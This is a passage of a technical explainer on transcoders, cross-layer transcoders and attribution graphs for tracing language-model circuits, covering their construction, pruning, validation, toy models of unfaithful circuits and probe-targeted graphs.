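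Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish-surname feature that helps activate a feature after the MLP block. Patching can confirm the link on one prompt, but it can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always have it. A transcoder makes these questions easier to answer by replacing the whole block.

### The transcoder and its edges

A transcoder has the equations of an SAE, with the MLP block's input as x:

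z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + c

Only the training target differs, because the transcoder has to match the block's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Feature i has the encoder vector eᵢ, a row of E, and the decoder direction dᵢ, a column of D.

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever feature i writes is still there when a transcoder in a later layer reads the stream. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j on the same token is therefore

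zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed after training, so it describes the link between the two features on every prompt. Researchers can also replace dᵢ with token embeddings to score each token against a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", so researchers could identify it as a feature for mainly Polish surnames before looking at any text that activated it.

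Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed product is a property of the transcoder, and applies to the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP block. The product also gives only a contribution to feature j's input, which may not be enough to activate feature j. Another problem is interference. In *Circuit Tracing*, many of the largest positive products linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so those links probably have no effect. This is one reason most studies trace single prompts, where they can ignore inactive features.

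### One feature for many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea to the whole model. Let x_k be the residual stream at layer k and y_m the real MLP output at layer m. Then

z_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_m = D_{1→m} z_1 + D_{2→m} z_2 + … + D_{m→m} z_m

JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds the feature's own threshold and sets any other value to zero. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer that it writes to. Training minimises

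Σ ‖ŷ_m − y_m‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ zᵢ)

where the first sum runs over layers, the second over features, and dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features, and a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

The CLT has extra decoders because ordinary transcoders often relearn the same feature at layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version in *Circuit Tracing* produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features at layer 1. The repetition across layers probably occurs because the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify old information to keep it readable. A single CLT feature can account for all of this amplification. For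 a capital-city analogy, the CLT shortened the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, though the model may actually take some of the steps that the CLT skips.

CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of about half the number of layers. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one.

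### Building an attribution graph

In a simple example from *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2.5 million features to trace Gemma-2-2B's computation on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

Researchers begin by running the model on the prompt and replacing its MLP blocks with the CLT. On its own, this replacement model would drift from the original because errors at one layer affect the next, so they build a local replacement model for this one prompt. They fix the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from every other token, and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. At each layer and token position, they also add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same activations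 and output as the original. The added differences guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. *Circuit Tracing* compares the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

The graph has four kinds of node: the token embeddings, the features active at each position, the errors, and the output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph does not explain how the errors arise.

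With attention and normalisation fixed, every direct effect of one node on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = z_s Σ_k e_t · (J_k d_{s,k})

Here z_s is the source's activation, d_{s,k} is the vector the source writes at layer k, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J_k carries a vector from the source's position at layer k to where the target reads, through residual connections and the fixed attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

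Suppose a "Texas" feature on the token "Dallas" has an activation of 4, and writes (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5) at layer 2. The target is a "say a capital" feature that reads the last token at layer 4, with encoder vector (0.6, 0.8). One attention head in layer 3 connects the two tokens. It has an attention weight of 0.5 and otherwise copies the vector unchanged, so J is multiplication by 0.5 for both writes. The two writes add up to (1.5, 0.5), and the edge is

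4 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 2.6

If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5, an error node contributes −0.4, and the other inputs contribute 2.6, the target's total input is 3.7. If this total exceeds the target's threshold, it is also the target's activation. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target.

Researchers also have to choose what the graph should explain, which is usually the logit of the next token. *circuit-tracer* starts from the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. It also accepts functions of the logits, such as the difference between two answers. In a joint report by five organisations on replications of the method, Nanda and Lindsey's list of open questions includes graphs that end at the readout of a linear probe. Palit and colleagues later built such graphs.

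### Pruning, labelling and checking

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In the example, the "Texas" feature supplies 2.6 out of 4.5, or 58% of the target's input, the "capital" feature 33% and the error 9%. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

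adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. If the "say a capital" feature supplies half of the input to the "Austin" logit, the "Texas" feature has an influence of 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29 through it. The default in *Circuit Tracing* is to keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that opposes the answer can survive pruning as easily as one that supports it.

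A person then labels each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. They also merge features with the same role into groups called supernodes. In a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough to replace this manual step, so two people could well draw different simplified graphs from the same data.

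Finally, researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features in the Dallas graph and a group of California features in the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The model therefore seems to represent the state as a step towards finding the capital, although these edits are large. *Circuit Tracing* reports that changing an answer often required negative multiples there too, and attributes this to its features capturing only part of each mechanism.

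If attention stays frozen during one of these tests, suppressing a feature removes the vector that the next feature responds to, so the test is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between them. The effects two or more steps later are more informative.

*Circuit Tracing* graphs how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One path in the graph works out the last digit, and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91. This second result counts against explaining the 8 in 98 as the last digit of 9 + 9, because the same reasoning would predict 6 + 6 here and an answer of 92.

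### How closely the replacement matches the model

The most demanding test is to run the CLT without adding back its errors. In this test, *Circuit Tracing* found that the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. This CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. A CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

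Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

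| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods explain almost the same share of each step, but the CLT explains far more of the whole path. A likely reason is that its paths are shorter. If 80% of the input to every node comes from known sources, then 64% of the influence can be traced over two steps, but only 41% over four.

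Pruning lowers completeness too, because the nodes it removes count as errors. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the graph pruned at the default setting had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Papers usually show only a hand-picked part of the pruned graph, and the researchers did not score these parts.

Some prompts produce more error nodes than others. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes obscure the important circuits in many cases.

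Neither score measures whether the original model works the way the graph describes. To check this, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features in the original model with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to use the graphs to choose which features to test, but researchers still need to run the tests.

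### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Earlier research on small transformers had already shown that an attention head attends to the token that followed the previous "Aunt".

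Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case. When asked when the Second World War ended, the model picks option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answers "B" because a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" is active. This doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess at how they direct attention.

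The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show how the model computes those patterns. The usual interventions can't reveal this omission, because they hold the patterns fixed too. Anthropic researchers have extended the graphs to attention, but as of 2026 the standard open tools still hold it fixed. By default, the graphs also leave out suppressed features. To explain why a model did not decline to answer, for example, researchers have to guess which "can't answer" features might have been active, typically by comparing a prompt about a well-known person with one about an invented name.

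### Transcoders against SAEs

Published results conflict on whether transcoders describe an MLP block as well as SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Without knowing which method had produced each feature, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's open collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, reports the opposite ranking on a different measure. With the same number of active features, replacing an MLP block's output with a transcoder's version raised the model's loss more than replacing it with the version from an SAE trained on that output.

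Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed a variant called a skip transcoder:

f(x) = D TopK(Ex + b) + Sx + c

TopK keeps the k most active features, and the matrix S carries part of the input straight to the output. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature, then tested how accurately the description predicted where the feature was active. In the table, k is 32, the accuracy comes from a version of the test called fuzzing, and a dash means they report no result.

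| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, accuracy of descriptions | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M, increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Gemma-2-2B, accuracy of descriptions | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, increase in loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

These results conflict with *Gemma Scope* less than the title suggests. Plain transcoders had much more interpretable features than SAEs, but they raised the loss more, as in *Gemma Scope*. Adding a skip connection put transcoders ahead on both measures. The remaining conflict is with Dunefsky and colleagues, and differences in training may explain it. *Gemma Scope* lists several possible explanations, including Gemma 2's gated MLP blocks and the use of JumpReLU, which helps SAEs more than transcoders. Shi and colleagues add that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully.

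The skip connection is also less useful for tracing than its lower loss suggests. S is an ordinary dense matrix, so whatever passes through it reaches the output without appearing as a feature. In the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs better than plain ones, but their replacement scores were generally no better. Fine-tuning the transcoders to match the model's output didn't raise the replacement score either. It fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, even though the divergence from the original output fell from 0.33 to 0.20. CLTs had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

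All these comparisons rely on indirect measures because nobody knows the true parts of a real MLP block. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. On this model, the transcoder had 3.8 times lower error than an SAE trained on the MLP output, and its vectors were 52.6% more similar to the true ones. This is the most direct evidence for preferring transcoders, although a model designed to be sparse may suit them unusually well.

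*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a different challenge with its subtitle, "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If that holds widely, researchers could read parts of these graphs from the model's own neurons without training a dictionary. In *Circuit Tracing*, though, graphs built from the most active neurons did clearly worse than graphs built from either kind of transcoder.

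Transcoders are therefore the better choice for tracing, and a CLT is preferable if a trained one is available. An SAE is still the natural tool for splitting a probe's score into features, because the probe reads the residual stream and a transcoder describes only what the MLP blocks add to it.

### Open tools

Researchers can now do all of this with the *circuit-tracer* library, which computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs the interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works with ready-made per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen 3 models, and with CLTs for the Gemma and Llama models. Running it on Gemma-2-2B requires one graphics card with about 15 GB of memory. The website Neuronpedia lets users apply the same method without programming, and they had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report.

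In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a new CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, with about a million features, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to trace how Gemma 3 combines images and words.

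### A case study: how models handle several languages

Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models translate other languages into something like English internally. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies relied mainly on "static probing methods", which can't capture how information changes from layer to layer. They chose cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for this reason.

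They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model with no English at all. They then trained CLTs on equal amounts of each language, so that the features would not favour the dominant one. For each feature, they worked out the share p of its active passages that came from each language, and calculated the entropy

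H = −Σ p log p

They scaled this to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was the same for every mixture, including the one without English, where entropy peaked at layers 5 and 6. English therefore isn't necessary for a shared representation to form. The four-layer models did not show the pattern. A feature that responds to full stops in every language would also have an entropy close to 1, so high entropy alone doesn't prove that the middle layers share meanings.

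These results didn't require a graph. The entropy curve is a layer profile made from features instead of probe accuracies, and a probe for language at each layer would also have shown a change with depth. The objection to probing is right on a narrower point, which is that a series of probes can't show which earlier features produced the later ones.

In the attribution graphs for prompts such as a list of the seasons in French, English and German, the paths ran through groups of middle-layer features shared across the languages, and then through a few language features near the output. Some of these late features were active on 50–100% of tokens in their language. Their input came from early features and the tokens themselves, so the model seems to carry the identity of the language alongside the shared meaning and use it at the end. The finding here is where the input comes from. Every edge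 in an attribution graph is linear by construction, so the method itself guarantees the result Harrasse and colleagues stress, that the late features read this information linearly.

The researchers also used the graphs to choose which features to change. When they set one language's late features to zero and added those of another, the right word in the second language moved well up the model's ranking. To get it to first place, they usually had to change more features or search for the right strength, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

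To find out why the models still did worse in other languages, they fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, updated the CLT to match, and looked for the features that had changed most. Most were in the last layers. That fits their explanation that the late language features had been too weak, but fine-tuning on Arabic would make Arabic words more likely whatever the original problem was. The graphs for Arabic prompts are more informative. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, had split many Arabic words into small fragments, and features up to layer 3 were rejoining them. A probe could have shown that Arabic words become readable late, but researchers would have had to suspect the tokenizer before training a probe for word fragments.

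## Where a transcoder's circuit departs from the model's own

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so it can lead to the right answer and still be wrong about how the model got there. Similarly, two programs can produce the same sorted list by different methods. Training constrains a transcoder more than matching final answers would, because it compares the transcoder's output with the real MLP output at every layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, likens this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to use the same method. But the transcoder can still differ from the model within a step, and a CLT can also be wrong about which steps depend on which.

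Olah calls this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness and considers it more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE legitimately describes an activation if it reconstructs it from understandable features, but a transcoder that uses a different method from the model may not match the model's results on unfamiliar inputs.

### A feature for a repeated input

In Olah's toy model, the layer to be explained computes the absolute value of each entry of a vector:

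yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The true circuit therefore has two features per entry, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained transcoders on vectors whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1, and the transcoders learned almost exactly these features.

He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

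p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The transcoder has a feature that is active on the input p and writes p as its output. This output is correct, but the real layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised a case that the model did not.

Memorising p lowers the sparsity penalty because it requires only one active feature, while the true circuit requires three, one for each entry of p that equals 1. Olah's penalty, like the one for CLTs, comes close to counting active features, so the penalty on p falls by about two-thirds. Accordingly, the features for the three entries shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The reduction depends on how often p appears and how strong the penalty is, and Olah found that the product of the two determined whether memorised features formed.

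Such a feature gives wrong predictions about interventions. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, so that the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1. Lowering the second entry of p from 1 to 0.5 lowers the activation to 0.5. Unless other features compensate, the transcoder then outputs 0.5 for all three entries, whereas the real layer outputs 1, 0.5 and 1. An attribution graph for p would also show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the real layer each depends on only one.

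This difference is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's, ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖², which largely removed the memorised feature. He presents this result as preliminary. A transcoder could lower this penalty in an unintended way, by learning barely active features with large weights. Matching the Jacobian perfectly might also be a mistake in a real model, because neurons in superposition add small effects that a good explanation should leave out.

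### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a failure specific to CLTs. Its toy model has two MLP layers, with weights that the researchers set by hand. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the model computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

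g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for c and d with g and h. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders preserved the two steps, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h. Under a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used no second-layer features. Its eight live features, all in the first layer, worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. In the CLT's circuit, the inputs lead directly to the answer and the intermediate values have no effect, but in the real model, ablating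 the second-layer neuron removes the answer.

This is again a result of the penalty. When the answer is yes, a two-step explanation needs three active features, one for each pair and one for the answer, while the lookup table needs one. That feature has to write to both layers, but the extra decoder vectors add relatively little to the penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, whereas the lengths of four single-layer features would add up to 4. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

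A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs, but in a language model it might need far more features than the CLT has. That would favour learning the real steps, so the toy model can't show how common these shortcuts are in language models.

### Whether new data would reveal a shortcut

One reader of the researchers' write-up suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −0.5, for example, the real model gives e = 1, g = 0.5 and i = 0.5. The CLT's training did not determine what its lookup table should give for these inputs, so the table could easily be wrong. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

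Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea and thought it might also work on real language models. He agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but not that matching behavior proves a replacement is faithful. For example, two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Another reader asked whether the shortcut mattered, since a single MLP layer could compute the whole function. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

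Testing a circuit on new data can therefore show that it is unfaithful, but can't prove that it is faithful. Interventions inside the model can detect differences that no new prompt would reveal. The difference between Lange's two multipliers matters in practice because editing an intermediate sum would affect them differently, and researchers use attribution graphs largely to predict the effects of such edits.

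### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The evidence from real models is more tentative. Lange's team trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT features' contribution to the most likely token came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution of per-layer features was spread fairly evenly across layers. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but a CLT working as intended would also favour early layers, because it represents a lasting feature once instead of relearning it at every layer. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different projects, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

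One detailed example is a passage from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which Gemma continues with "sell". In the per-layer transcoder graph, features for forms of the word "sell" combined with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder graph had no counterpart to these features. Its "sell" feature drew mainly on first- and second-layer features, many of which only identified tokens, as if the model had memorised the licence.

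The steering results favour the per-layer account because they show that the verb features can influence the answer. They don't show that the model normally relies on those features, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case. Licences are also repeated word for word across the internet, so based on Olah's toy model, we would expect a transcoder to learn memorised features for them.

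### Features that match single neurons

In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLP blocks they replace. A strongly active neuron has, to a good approximation, one direction that it reads and one that it writes, just as a feature does. The paper calls a feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones have 0.)

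In the late layers of the Gemma models, the share of neuron features in the dictionary rose from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Neuron features accounted for a much larger share of all feature activations, from 57.9% to 82.8%, because they are active far more often than other features. They also made up about 40% or more of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs. They were less common in early layers.

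Neuron features seem to be the most faithful part of a transcoder. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's was about 0.3 with all features, about the same with neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with the remaining features. Neuron features were also more stable. When two transcoders with about 256,000 features each were trained from different random weights, only about 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were neuron features.

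The remaining features may still be useful, since many respond to a particular two-word phrase, which single neurons almost never do. The Jacobian also covers only small changes, and Olah doesn't expect even a good transcoder to match it perfectly. Still, a path made of neuron features deserves more trust than one made of features that would disappear if somebody retrained the transcoder.

A preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But CLTs are meant to capture features that several layers compute together, and such a feature wouldn't match any one neuron even if the model did compute it.

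### What the graph holds fixed

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the errors in a graph are specific to one input. Suppose an MLP block writes 5 along some direction and the transcoder's features account for 3. The error node supplies the other 2 as a constant. If an edit to an earlier feature would make the real block write 0, the replacement might still write 2, because the error node doesn't respond to changes in whatever produced the error.

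The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the Boolean toy model, the CLT had no reconstruction error, but the circuit was still wrong. Conversely, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction. The result matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite reconstructing the MLP outputs less accurately.

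A small, readable circuit also leaves out more than errors. Shi and colleagues note that the SAE feature circuits that Marks and colleagues had interpreted earlier had a faithfulness of only 0.21. On this scale, 0 means doing no better than with every node replaced by its average, and 1 means matching the full model.

A graph also assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on five pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. These SAEs keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features on each token. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In one pair, the graph's prediction of the next layer's activations was typically off by 74% of the size of the real change. Recomputing which features would be active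 reduced the error to 12%.

But the corrected prediction matched the model's output less well on subject–verb agreement. When a feature crosses the cutoff, its activation jumps between zero and a much larger value, although the model's own activations may have barely changed. So the SAE's cutoff produced some of the change that the original graph missed. Li didn't test transcoders, but CLTs with JumpReLU also have cutoffs that could cause similar jumps.

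### A test on a known circuit

Researchers can test a CLT more directly on a real model if they already know part of the circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete a year later than 1711. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, and Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same circuit with per-layer transcoders. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that contributed most to the ten likeliest answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts to see which answers each feature promoted.

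The CLT recovered part of the known mechanism. Several influential features in late layers promoted larger years, and in ordinary text they were active just before large numbers. But these features depended less on the starting year than the original neurons did. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90.

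Other features looked more like entries in a lookup table. One contributed only when the starting year was 11, and promoted answers close to 11. Another contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14. A different feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was most active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposites.

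These narrow features resemble the shortcuts in the toy models, but the test doesn't show that they are unfaithful. Choosing features on a single prompt favours those specialised for the year 1711, whereas the original study combined many prompts. The comparison also measured only what each feature's output contributed to the answer, without ablating the feature in GPT-2. The CLT found relevant features with much less manual work than the original analysis, but a researcher with only this graph would probably have described a messier mechanism than the one already known.

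### Several circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that a model has only one circuit for a task, which we make when we ask whether a circuit matches the model's own. They studied connections between GPT-2's attention heads and MLP blocks instead of transcoder features. The model had to name the right person in sentences about, for example, John giving Mary a book. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

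The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and both got every answer right. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

This is strong evidence that a successful circuit need not be unique, but the evidence against a common core is weaker. With only those 11 shared connections, accuracy was over 90%, and with only three of them it was 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, they found accurate circuits only after splitting the task by the order of the names. So no single connection is essential, but the model does seem to depend heavily on this small group.

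A search over so many connections may also find a circuit that can do the task but doesn't do it the way the full model does, much as a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Stricter requirements narrow the possibilities. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to get the answer right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. But some of the additional shared connections may be unrelated to the task.

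Circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 circuits for copying a sequence, extracted from five Pythia models using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped copy common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits also change substantially when researchers resample or paraphrase the prompts.

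Attribution graphs don't involve this kind of search, since the same dictionary and prompt always give the same graph before pruning. The uncertainty comes from the dictionary, because retraining it may change most of its features. So if two graphs for the same prompt differ, as they do for the software licence, that doesn't prove either is wrong. To choose between them, researchers have to find an intervention for which the two graphs predict different results.

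### Checking a circuit against a layer profile

Probes could help find such an intervention, because a layer profile doesn't depend on the dictionary, though this check is only a proposal. Suppose a CLT graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas has a single step, in which a feature at layer 2 leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Researchers could train probes at every layer for the state and for its capital. If the state becomes readable at layer 4, two layers after the graph's only step, and the capital at layer 9, the model has an intermediate quantity that the graph leaves out. The graph would then conflict with the profile, and the CLT may have taken a shortcut. The capital's late appearance would not be a conflict in itself, because a CLT feature can read from layer 2 and write its answer at layer 9.

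Several things would make the result inconclusive:

- The two probes might detect the same thing, because a state and its capital always go together. The training prompts would need to include questions about the state that have nothing to do with its capital.
- The model might represent the state without using it to find the capital.
- The state might have been present before layer 4 in a form that a linear probe can't read.
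- The missing step might be in an error node, in the attention patterns or among the pruned nodes, in which case the graph is incomplete but its direct path could still be real.
- The profile averages over many prompts, while the graph describes one.

Agreement between the probe's profile and the CLT's circuit would not show that the circuit matches the model's own either. In the Boolean toy model, e + f + g + h is 2 after the first layer when the answer is yes, and at most 1 otherwise. A linear probe could therefore read the answer perfectly there, although the model doesn't compute it until the second layer. The probe's profile would then agree with the CLT's false one-step circuit.

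An ablation would be more informative. In the Dallas example, researchers could remove the state's probe direction at layer 4 and see whether the capital's probe score at layer 9 falls more than it does when they remove random directions of similar size. A clearly larger fall would be evidence that the direct path isn't the whole explanation, unless the state direction also carried information about the capital. If the score stayed the same, the direct path could be right, or the model could represent the state somewhere the probe had missed.

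## Tracing the circuit behind a probe's score

Most attribution graphs end at the logit of the next token. In Concept-Targeted Attribution (CTA), Palit and colleagues end the graph at a probe score instead, so it traces how the features on one prompt made a property readable to the probe.

### A graph that ends at a probe

In the example of the harassment report that quotes a toxic message, the model predicts "removed" next. Suppose two features affect the residual stream at the last token. An "insult" feature on the quoted message has an activation of 5 and adds (0.4, 0.2) per unit of activation. A "content moderation" feature has an activation of 4 and adds (0, 0.9) per unit. The toxicity probe uses the direction (1, 0), and the logit for "removed" depends on the direction (0, 1).

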